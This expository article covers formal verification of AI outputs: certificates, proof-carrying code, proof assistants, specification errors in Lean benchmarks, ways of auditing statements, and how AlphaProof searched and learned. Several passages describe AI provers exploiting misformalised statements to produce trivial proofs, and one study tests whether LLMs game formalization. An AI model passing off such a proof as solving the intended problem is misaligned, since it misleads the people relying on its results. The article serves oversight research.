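# Formal verification of AI outputs: what proof checking and verified computation can and cannot guarantee

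## How an output can be checked without trusting the system that produced it

Formal verification uses machine-checked proof to establish that a theorem follows from its axioms, or that a program or design meets a precise statement of what it must do. Logicians and computer scientists have worked on it since the late 1960s, at first for mathematics and for software whose failure would have serious consequences. Artificial intelligence researchers became interested more recently. A large language model can write a long proof or program in minutes, but nobody can follow how the model arrived at it, and mistakes in it can be hard to spot. Verification avoids the need to trust the model by requiring each output to come with something that a small independent program can check.

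A producer, which may be a person, an ordinary program or a trained model, does the hard work of finding an answer. A consumer, who has no reason to trust the producer, runs a simple check on that answer. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare this with cryptography, where a prover sends a certificate and a verifier checks it. They argue that because the checker is small and independent, a result that passes deserves high confidence, however complex or unreliable the search that produced it.

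### The parts of a check

A specification states precisely, in a formal language, what an output must satisfy. A certificate is data delivered with the output that lets a checker confirm that the output meets the specification. The checker is the program that accepts or rejects the certificate. A formal proof is one kind of certificate, but others are much simpler.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program returns only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program also returns evidence for its answer. For "yes", it returns the colouring, and the checker examines each link. For "no", it returns a closed loop with an odd number of links. Colours have to alternate along a loop, so after an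 odd number of links the starting point would need to be the other colour. Mehlhorn and his collaborator Näher turned to this method after finding a bug in their own algorithm library's test for whether a network can be drawn flat without crossings.

The same example shows the difference between soundness and completeness, which people often confuse. A checker is sound if it never accepts a certificate for a false statement. A method of certification is complete if every true statement of the relevant kind has a certificate that the checker accepts. A consumer who is given an odd loop needs only soundness, which the argument about alternating colours establishes. Completeness here means that every network without a valid colouring contains an odd loop. As McConnell and colleagues point out, the consumer need not know this. If it were false, producers would sometimes have no certificate to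 deliver, but nobody would accept a wrong answer.

The usual tool for mathematics and software is a proof assistant, in which people or programs write theorems and proofs formally and a machine checks them. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, makes the final decision on a proof. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's reference kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a research checker for machine code with a trusted base of under 2,700 lines.

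The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a proof's acceptance to mean what it is supposed to mean, and it is larger than the kernel. *Trust*, a web document on what users of Lean rely on, includes the soundness of Lean's logic, the hardware and the operating system. Anyone who relies on a proof about source code when running the compiled program also relies on the compiler.

### Where the design comes from

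Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath, begun in 1968, required the user to write out every detail of a proof. De Bruijn stressed that checking such a proof by program brings a real gain in reliability, even though programs are often faulty, because a program that only tests whether each step follows one of a few logical rules can be short enough for a logician to read. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk turned this point into a test for proof assistants. Their "de Bruijn criterion" requires that a small program be able to check the system's proofs independently, though the proofs themselves may run to megabytes.

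Robin Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF (1972), ran on a machine with about one megabyte of memory, which large proofs could fill. Its successor, Edinburgh LCF, carried out each proof step and then discarded it, keeping only the theorem. To prevent users from creating theorems without proving them, Milner made theorems a protected data type. *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015) explains that the programming language lets only the functions for the logic's axioms and inference rules create values of that type. Users can then write their own proof-search programs, called tactics, however they like. A bad tactic can fail or waste time, but it cannot produce a false theorem as long as the rules and their implementation are correct.

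Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, insists that the LCF design is an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion, although people sometimes treat it as a version of it. An LCF system in its original form produces no certificate, so a sceptic has to trust its kernel, whereas a sceptic can check a stored proof with a checker they wrote themselves. For outputs from an unknown AI system, the stored proof looks like the better fit because the producer and consumer need not share any software.

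In either design, the consumer must keep the original question. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a teaching prover with a 234-line checker and a 2026 audit of a sibling program. The audit found that four defects together had let the sibling announce a finished proof of Peirce's law, a principle of classical logic, when it had none. The program had treated the search component's report of success as final. Peano Lab therefore stores the user's goal separately and passes that copy to the checker. Otherwise, a faulty tactic could replace the goal with an easier one and prove that instead.

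George Necula extended the idea from theorems to programs. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) asked how an operating system could safely run machine code from a stranger. A digital signature shows who wrote the code, but a trusted author can still make mistakes. Necula set out the general method in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy: which operations the code may perform, under what conditions, and what must hold when it starts and finishes.
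2. The producer compiles the program and computes from it a single logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy. The producer then proves it and attaches the proof.
3. The consumer computes the verification condition again from the code that actually arrived, and checks that the attached proof proves that formula.
4. The code runs as often as the consumer likes, with no further safety checks while it runs.

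Step 3 protects against tampering because if somebody alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program is also safe. The method also allows faster code. Necula's network packet filters, hand-written in machine code, ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the interpreted language that operating systems used for safety.

The guarantee covers only what the policy requires. Necula's main example is a function that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires it to read only valid memory and, if it finishes, to return an integer, so a function that always returned zero would also pass.

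### One multiplication, and a harder kind of claim

Suppose an untrusted system reports that 8051 is not prime, because 8051 = 83 × 97. The two factors are the certificate, which the checker verifies by multiplying them. The checker doesn't need to know how the system found the factors, though the search may have taken a long time. *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (Pratt, 1975) retells how Frank Cole spent "three years of Sundays" factorising 2<sup>67</sup> − 1. In 1903 he convinced a meeting of mathematicians in a few minutes, without speaking, by writing out the multiplication.

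Now suppose the system adds that 97 has no factors. There is no missing factor to exhibit. For 97 the consumer can simply try 2, 3, 5 and 7, but trial division is hopeless for a number with 300 digits. Pratt found a certificate of another kind. For 97 it consists of the number 5 and the factorisation 96 = 2<sup>5</sup> × 3, and the checker computes three remainders on division by 97:

- 5<sup>96</sup> leaves 1
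- 5<sup>48</sup> leaves 96
- 5<sup>32</sup> leaves 35

The remainders of successive powers of 5 on division by 97 repeat in a cycle, and the first line shows that the cycle's length divides 96. If the length were less than 96, it would also divide 96/2 = 48 or 96/3 = 32, and one of the other two remainders would be 1, but neither is. So the cycle has length 96 and includes every remainder from 1 to 96. If 97 had a factor *f* strictly between 1 and 97, then *f* would appear in the cycle, which would make some power of 5, and every later power, divisible by *f*. But 5<sup>96</sup> leaves 1 on division by 97 and therefore also on division by *f*, so 97 has no such factor.

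The argument needs 2 and 3 to be prime, so in general the certificate is a tree. It includes a smaller certificate for each prime factor *q* of *p* − 1, which in turn includes certificates for the prime factors of *q* − 1, and so on down to 2. Pratt proved that the system is sound and complete and that the certificate for a prime *p* needs at most 4 log<sub>2</sub> *p* lines, which is under 4,000 for a 300-digit prime. The producer still has to factorise *p* − 1, which may be very hard. *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (Wimmer and Noschinski, 2013) gives proofs of soundness, completeness and the size bound that were checked by a proof assistant.

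"This formula has no solution" is also a negative claim. For example, a formula might set three conditions on the true-or-false variables *a* and *b*: *a* or *b* is true, *b* is true or *a* is false, and *b* is false. The first two conditions force *b* to be true whatever the value of *a*, but the third requires it to be false. A list of such steps ending in a contradiction is a certificate that no solution exists, but it may be extremely long. Pratt mentions a conjecture of complexity theory (NP ≠ coNP) which, if true, means that some unsolvable formulas have no short, quickly checkable certificate in any system.

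### Four activities that go by the name of verification

The word "verified", applied to an output, can refer to at least four activities, which rule out different errors. The expression *n*² + *n* + 41 shows how three of them differ.

Testing on sample inputs rules out failure only on those inputs. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but not for 40. If the samples are random, 300 passes in a row also give about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This holds only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the samples, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an adversary.

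Exact evaluation means computing one case completely, without rounding. For example, *n*² + *n* + 41 equals 1681 at *n* = 40, which is 41 × 41, so the expression does not always give primes. The multiplication of 83 by 97 was also a check of this kind. Exact evaluation settles the case computed, but it settles a general claim only when it finds a counterexample or when there are few enough cases to check them all.

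A formal proof covers every case within the specification, even when there are infinitely many. The value of *n*² + *n* + 41 is always odd because *n*² + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1) is a product of neighbouring integers and therefore even. If the axioms and the checker are sound, no search will find an even value. Certificates also improve ordinary testing. McConnell and colleagues observe that conventional tests need inputs with known correct answers, whereas a certifying program is tested on every input it receives.

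Simulation with an approximate model, such as density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method for computing the energy of a material, is a different kind of check. It can rule out candidates that fail according to the model. More computing power reduces the numerical error in solving the model's equations, but not the error from the model's differences with reality. Measuring that error requires comparison with experiment or a better model.

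### What no algorithm can decide

A program can check a formal proof mechanically by comparing each step with the rules of inference, which are finite patterns, and it always finishes with a yes or a no. Barendregt and Wiedijk state that whether something is a proof of a given statement is decidable, but whether a statement has a proof is in general undecidable. A program could list all possible proofs in order of length and would eventually reach a proof of any provable statement. But there is no general way to compute when it should stop searching, because no computable bound on the length of the shortest proof exists.

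A related limit, Rice's theorem, applies to programs. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, an algorithm that could always decide whether a program returns 0 on every input could also be used to solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. To find out whether a program P halts, we would write a new program that ignores its input, runs P, and then returns 0. This new program returns 0 on every input exactly when P halts.

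It is still possible to prove things about particular programs. Proof-carrying code requires the producer to supply the proof, so the consumer never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe and can reject any program that comes without a proof. Necula adds that the producer may change the program to make the proof easier, for example by inserting a bounds check before an array access.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a formal system can prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem is that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic has a statement in its own language that it can neither prove nor refute. The theorem applies to systems whose axioms an algorithm can recognise, as a proof assistant's logic must be. Each such system therefore cannot prove some truths of arithmetic.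 The second theorem is that the system cannot prove its own consistency. The consistency of a proof assistant's logic therefore remains an assumption in the trusted base, or is proved in a stronger logic that must also be trusted.

A failed search for a proof shows little. The statement may be false, true but unprovable in that system, or provable by an argument the search did not reach in time. Failure is informative only when the search procedure is known to be complete and to terminate, as it is for elementary geometry, which Alfred Tarski proved decidable. In other cases, concluding that a statement is false requires a certificate for its negation.

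### From intention to use

Between what somebody wants and what somebody does with a verified output lie five links:

intention → specification → certificate → checker → use

If a sound checker accepts a certificate, the certificate fits the specification. No checker can determine whether the specification expresses the intention behind it, because the intention is not among the checker's inputs. Freer and Subramanian call the danger of a mismatch specification risk. Paulson considers this risk moderate in mathematics, where most definitions already exist, and serious wherever people formalise a real-world problem. He complains that in computer security he has often seen researchers model a protocol in a dubious way that favours the result they wanted.

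*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends proof-carrying code to AI systems. It proposes that an AI system return each answer with a machine-checkable proof that the answer complies with rules a named authority has published. One of its case studies is computing tax. The paper explicitly does not address whether the rules are correctly formalised or whether the input documents are authentic. If the formal rules misstate the tax code, or the income statement is forged, the proof can still pass the check and the taxpayer will file the wrong amount.

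## Writing a specification and testing whether it says what was meant

A checker compares one formal text with another. Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, takes a trusted Lean statement and an untrusted submission, and accepts the submission only if it proves exactly that statement. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used Comparator to grade AI systems on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. They also had to supply the 68 trusted statements. They took 50 from an existing library and had an AI pipeline draft the other 18. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, then read each draft to confirm that it expressed the original problem.

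An AI system can draft a specification and a second system can criticise the draft, but both work from a description in ordinary language. If that description is vague or mistaken, only the person who wants the result, or someone who knows the subject well, can tell what it should have said.

### Sorting a list, in three attempts

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and a proof that it works. An obvious specification is that no entry in the output is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no entries out of order.

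The specification needs to connect the output to the input, so the next attempt adds "and has the same set of elements as the input". This rules out an empty output for a non-empty input. But a set records only which values occur, not how often, so the program may still turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The third attempt requires each value to occur as many times in the output as in the input. For the input [3, 1, 3], the three specifications accept or reject five possible outputs as follows.

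| Output | In order | In order, same set | In order, same multiplicities |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | accept | reject | reject |
| [1, 3] | accept | accept | reject |
| [1, 1, 3] | accept | accept | reject |
| [3, 1, 3] | reject | reject | reject |
| [1, 3, 3] | accept | accept | accept |

The last specification allows only one output for a list of numbers, but several for customer records sorted by age, since two customers of the same age may appear in either order. If that order matters, the specification needs a further condition.

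The first two attempts are too weak, but a specification can also be too strict. If "in order" requires each entry to be strictly smaller than the next, then no program can meet the specification, because the input [3, 1, 3] has no acceptable output.

A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that nothing satisfies its hypotheses, so it requires nothing. Suppose the program only has to handle lists without repeats, and the author writes this as "for all positions *i* and *j*, the entries at *i* and *j* differ", forgetting to say that *i* and *j* are different positions. Every entry equals itself, so only the empty list meets the hypothesis. The program that always returns the empty list passes again, this time with a valid proof that it sorts correctly.

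### Familiar symbols with unfamiliar meanings

Lean requires every function to return a value for every input of the right type. Division therefore needs a value at zero, and Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, sets 1/0 = 0. Subtracting natural numbers can't give a negative result, so 3 − 5 = 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) notes that the real square root of −1 is also 0.

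These conventions change the meaning of statements that look familiar. "No real number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0" is true in a textbook but false in Lean, where *x* = 0 satisfies it. For natural numbers, *a* − *b* + *b* need not equal *a*, since 3 − 5 is 0 and so 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. The conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, because Mathlib's theorems about division assume a nonzero divisor where necessary.

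The result of a calculation can also depend on the type of number. In Lean, 1/2 × 2 is 1 for fractions but 0 for natural numbers, where division rounds down. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open research conjectures, and explains why this is a problem for questions that ask for a number. If the question is "1/2 × 2 = ?", Lean infers the type from both sides of the equation, including the answer, so a solver could answer 0 or 1 and prove either. The collection now fixes the type of the answer in advance.

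Library definitions can be just as surprising. In Mathlib, a polynomial has a coefficient for every exponent, and all those above its degree are zero. One definition in the collection was meant to pick out the polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it also required these zeros to be odd, so no polynomial qualified.

### Proofs of an easier problem

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a post on the Lean community's forum on 30 November, Nguyễn (2025) said that Harmonic's theorem-proving system, Aristotle, had proved Erdős Problem 124 by itself. The problem is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of a few given whole-number bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, with each power of each base used at most once. The fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to 1.

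Within an hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right before anyone got excited. He also remarked on how short the proof was. About three hours after the announcement, Bloom explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem. The harder one is in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, and the easier one is in two problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997. Aristotle had solved the easier version, and its proof seemed to have no bearing on the harder one. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion.

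In the harder version, the bases have no common factor and the sum may not use the smallest powers, in particular the number 1. In the version that Aristotle solved, the sum may use 1, which is the zeroth power of every base, and the proof takes a few lines. Brown's criterion applies to a list of whole numbers in increasing order that starts with 1. If each number is at most one more than the sum of those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of some of them. For a base *d*, the powers below a number *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Adding this over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, so the list of powers meets the criterion. If the sum may not use 1, the criterion does not apply and the argument fails.

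Accounts differ on whose mistake this was. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it a misformalisation that nobody detected until an AI system found a trivial proof. Bloom considers the formal statement correct for a problem that Erdős asked in at least one place, though he speculates that Erdős may have miswritten it. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement at first contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Bloom's account seems better, because the important omission was already in Erdős's 1997 papers. Comparing the Lean text with those papers would not have revealed the omission, and finding it took someone who also knew the 1996 paper.

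Problem 480 is a clearer case of bad translation. The formal statement required *m* ≠ 0 where it should have required *n* ≠ 0, and the mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof that relied on the error.

The word "density" in Problem 741 is ambiguous. An agent from Google DeepMind disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the claim for lower density is still open. The agent had resolved nine formal statements from the Erdős collection. Adamczewski and Bloom trace these statements to seven problems and count only four of the problems as unambiguously resolved.

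None of this requires a system to look for loopholes, since a prover searches for any proof of the statement it receives. The risk might be greater when one model writes both the statement and the proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested this with two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 303 first-order logic problems that required the model to write its own axioms. Between 87% and 99% of the results compiled, and the study found no evidence of systematic gaming when a model wrote the axioms and the proof together.

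### How to audit a specification

It helps to fix the statement before anyone looks for a proof. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) recommends "challenge files", in which a trusted party writes the theorem and leaves the proof blank, though Rute warns that the statement itself may be wrong. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that Boris Alexeev had Aristotle complete the formal proof for Erdős Problem 367 but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against AI exploits. Five tests can then show whether the statement is right.

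The surest way to check that something meets a theorem's hypotheses is to construct an example. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) presents a partly formalised result about a class of geometric spaces. The known examples are the Wolf spaces, which the paper's Lean code did not yet construct. The paper ranks constructing them among its most important remaining goals, because doing so would show that something satisfies the formal definitions.

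*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an automatic test for contradictory hypotheses, for use when it is hard to build an example that satisfies them. The test replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary proposition and runs the same proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other and anything follows from a contradiction. The team added this test after a failure on a statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals. A translation of the Lean code back into English had passed as faithful, but two of the hypotheses could not both hold. The test can still miss contradictory hypotheses if the proof does not use the contradiction.

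**Trying to prove the negation.** Google DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on its collection of formal statements, looking for both proofs and disproofs. *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the results mainly reveals faulty statements. An unexpectedly easy proof is as much a warning as a disproof. The Lebrun–Salamon team deliberately looked for such warnings by having a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result than they thought reachable, or to refute one of the published theorems that their code assumed. A refutation would have shown that their formal assumptions were inconsistent.

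Test cases with known answers can reveal a faulty definition. Contributors to the DeepMind collection are encouraged to accompany each new definition with small theorems that it ought to satisfy. The collection has 2,144 such test statements and 608 more that develop basic facts about definitions, together 36% of the total. A test on *x* + 1 would have exposed the faulty definition of odd coefficients.

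**A specification can be tested with outputs known to be wrong.** In the sorting table, the second specification is shown to be flawed because it accepts the wrong output [1, 3]. Wrong outputs make better tests when each breaks only one requirement, since an output with several faults may be rejected for a reason the author had already thought of. The test set also needs a correct output that the specification must accept. Without one, the version that requires strictly increasing entries would look excellent because it rejects every wrong output in the table, even though it also rejects the correct one.

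If two people or systems formalise the same problem separately, a prover can try to show that each statement implies the other. But such a proof doesn't establish that the statements mean the same thing, because any two true statements imply each other. A proof that Fermat's Last Theorem implies 2 + 2 = 4, for example, can ignore the theorem and prove 2 + 2 = 4 directly. *SemantEq* (2026) therefore audits the equivalence proof after Lean has accepted it. The proof must rely on the assumed statement in every branch. It may use an outside fact to convert the goal into another form, but not a fact that simply states the goal.

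It takes less work to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in theoretical computer science, GPT-5.5 writes the Lean statement, and a separate GPT-5.5 call translates it back without seeing the original. One jury compares the two English versions, and another checks the Lean code for vacuous assumptions and trivial solutions. Each jury has three members from GPT-5.5 and three from Opus 4.8, and a statement passes only if at least two members from each model approve it on both juries. Opus 4.8 adds some independence, but GPT-5.5 writes the statement, translates it back and fills half of each jury, so one misreading could go unnoticed at several stages.

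*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) gives human readers a checklist from a project in quantum complexity theory. The reader compares each Lean statement with the paper being formalized, looking for extra hypotheses, changed quantifiers and weakened conclusions. The reader also searches the code for words such as "assumptions" and "bridge", which may mark steps that still depend on something unproved. Extra hypotheses are sometimes legitimate, so the checklist has a separate category for conditions that the paper leaves out but that appear necessary for a faithful formal version.

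### How often statements are wrong

Error rates vary widely with how carefully a collection was made. *Ground False* audited 367 formal statements in ProofNet, a standard benchmark for AI provers, using Lean checks, an AI judge and human review. It found 104 false statements and another 100 that were not false but didn't match the original problem, so 56% were unfaithful. The same procedure gave rates from 4.8% to 60% on six other benchmarks.

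Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, which contain about 10,300 problems, many of them duplicates. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which only 398 came with machine-checkable evidence of a defect. A single benchmark, ProverBench, accounted for 208 of those 398. Most of the remaining warnings mark possible hazards, such as a division without a guarantee that the divisor is not zero, so neither total is an error rate. The team also asked language models to find mismatches in 92 problems, many with known errors. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. That is accurate enough to help choose which statements a person should read first, but a person still has to read them.

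Such errors can lower or raise a prover's score. The same study corrected 20 unprovable statements on which two provers had scored zero, and one prover then solved three of them and the other solved two. Repairing ProofNet statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates.

Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, their 2026 audit of published proofs, separate the validity of a proof from the faithfulness of its statement. Their software runs four checks on each item:

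- It lists the axioms on which the proof relies.
- It searches for banned proof commands.
- It tries to find a counterexample to the statement.
- It scores how closely the formal statement matches the informal problem.

All 635 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B passed the check on axioms. Under a stricter rule that forbids relying on Lean's compiler, 11 of Kimina's 197 proofs failed. But on the test problems of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics, the matching score classed 15.2% of the statements DeepSeek proved as misaligned, so those proofs, though valid, may not prove what was intended.

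The 15.2% figure is weaker evidence than the result on axioms because it comes from SBERT, a model that measures how similar two texts are, rather than from people reading the statements. Yang and colleagues note that it is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate from expert annotation, but two methods can produce similar rates while flagging different problems. The audit had no proofs to check for a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, because its "released proofs" for miniF2F were the problem statements with placeholders instead of proofs.

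Expert review reduces errors but does not eliminate them. A reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics checks every contribution to the DeepMind collection, yet contributors have still had to fix 291 faulty statements. *Formal Conjectures* classes 48% of these as misrepresentation, such as a missing hypothesis or a wrong quantifier, and 35% as misunderstandings of how Lean treats types and operations. In 16 cases the mistake was in the source.

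A later audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. So only about 3% could have let a prover succeed without solving the intended problem. However, half of the sample was tests, textbook results and basic facts about definitions, which are usually simpler to state, so the rate may be higher among research problems.

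The risk of error also depends on the subject matter. *OEIS Open* (2026), which uses 492 conjectures about integer sequences formalised by an AI agent, argues that this risk is relatively low because such conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, whereas other fields need long chains of definitions. The paper does not present this as a measured result. Program specifications seem to be harder for AI systems to write. On VERINA, a benchmark of verified programming, the best model when the benchmark was released in 2025 wrote adequate specifications for only about half the tasks.

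### Whether the remaining question is a small one

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues that checking a theorem's translation into formal language takes far less work than checking its proof. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long for most people to check line by line, but the theorem's statement is short. If Lean checks the proof, a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the theorem. Miranda accepts that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, but he thinks the reduction in work could let people use formal methods to oversee AI systems whose arguments they cannot follow.

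Fermat's Last Theorem is a favourable example because its statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the Clay Millennium problems, can also be stated in one sentence, as the claim that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. But when Buzzard discussed it in November 2025, Mathlib had no definition of either quantity. Anyone formalising the conjecture has to write those definitions, and they have to be checked along with the rest of the statement. Miranda himself includes definitions and assumptions in what a person must understand.

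In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow distinguished famous conjectures from ordinary results in a preprint. He thinks an average referee would find it very hard to make sure that the Lean theorem matches the one in the preprint, even with a cooperative author. He proposed setting that problem aside and starting with famous conjectures.

The evidence mostly supports Chow. When many people will use a statement, auditing it once is worth the effort because they can then rely on it for years. Mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem in 2026, and formal proofs then confirmed both against statements already in the DeepMind collection. OpenAI's formalisation of its Navier–Stokes result also used a statement from the collection, although the company's paper and its Lean code do not match. Writing a formal statement can also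 improve the question. Several attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 showed that the original wording needed extra conditions, which the website now includes.

A specification that one company writes for its own program has no such community of readers. It may also be much longer than a conjecture, and nobody may have previously written down what the program is meant to do. Paulson thought a mistaken specification was most dangerous in real-world problems of this kind. The person who reads the specification may be the only safeguard against such a mistake.

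## Getting proofs from a learned prover

Once the statement is final, a person or program still has to find a proof. A learned prover is a trained model, or a system built on one, that searches for formal proofs. It can be useful even if most of its guesses are wrong, because the proof assistant checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow.

### One proof, step by step

People and models usually write Lean proofs as a series of tactics. Before each tactic, Lean shows the proof state, which lists the available assumptions and the goals still to prove. The theorem below states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the proof starts after the word `by`.

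```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

| Tactic | Effect | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
| `intro h` | assumes P ∧ Q and names it *h* | Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | splits the goal in two | Q, and separately P |
| `exact h.2` | uses the second half of *h* | P |
| `exact h.1` | uses the first half of *h* | nothing |

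A simple learned prover finds such a proof by running a loop.

1. The search program gives the model the current proof state as text.
2. The model proposes one or more tactics.
3. Lean tries each tactic and returns either a new proof state or an error.
4. The search program picks a state to work on next, which may be an earlier one.
5. When no goals remain, the kernel checks the finished proof against the original theorem.

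If the model had proposed `exact h.1` for the first of the two goals, Lean would have returned an error, because `h.1` proves P and the goal was Q. The search would then have tried another tactic from the same state.

While the tactics run, Lean builds a proof term. For this theorem, the term can be written `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, a function that takes a proof of "P and Q" and returns its two halves in the opposite order. The kernel checks only the term, so any wrong tactics the model tried first don't affect the check.

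In a 2026 presentation, the developers of Lean compare tactics to moves in a game. A chess position usually allows a few dozen moves, but a tactic is a piece of text that can refer to any of the more than 270,000 theorems in Mathlib. It can also introduce a new object. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tactic that introduces the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, the main idea in a standard proof that there are infinitely many primes. A prover can't find such a step by going through a fixed list of moves.

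### How AlphaProof searched and learned

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024, and Hubert and colleagues published its method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof's central component is a neural network with 3 billion parameters. The network takes a proof state as input and outputs candidate tactics and an estimate of how many more steps the proof needs.

A tree search uses both outputs. It adapts a rule from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. From a state *s*, the search picks the tactic *a* with the highest value of

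*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*(*s*) · *π*(*a* | *s*)<sup>1/*τ*</sup> · √*N*(*s*) / (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1)

The first term is larger for tactics that seem closer to finishing the proof. If about *k* steps remain, *Q* is *γ*<sup>*k*−1</sup> for a constant *γ* below 1, so a tactic with one step left scores 1 and a tactic with five steps left scores *γ*<sup>4</sup>. In the second term, *π* is the probability that the network gives the tactic, and the constant *τ* controls how much that probability matters. *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the search has tried the tactic, *N*(*s*) counts all tries from that state, and *c*(*s*) is a factor that grows slowly with *N*(*s*). The second term is therefore large for tactics to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried.

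When a tactic such as `constructor` splits a goal, the search has to prove every part. AlphaProof bases the value of such a state on the number of steps in its longest branch instead of the total across all branches, which favors splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from human proofs in Mathlib. The next stage required far more formal problems than people had written. The team fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It translated each problem many ways, producing about 80 million statements. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, this translator got 60% right on the first try. Mistranslations matter less here than in a published theorem, because nobody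 relies on the statement and AlphaProof could still learn from trying to prove or disprove it.

During reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, a scheduler gave AlphaProof statements and chose at random whether it should try to prove or disprove each one. Each tactic earned a reward of −1, which favoured short proofs, and Lean's verdict determined when an attempt had succeeded. The network learned only from proofs and disproofs that Lean had accepted. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU-days.

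AlphaProof continued to train after it received the hardest problems. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. A specialised copy of AlphaProof then trained on these variants and the original. Hubert and colleagues report the share of problems solved at four levels of compute per problem, excluding the compute used for earlier training.

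| Computing per problem | miniF2F | Past Olympiads | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Olympiad column leaves out geometry, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

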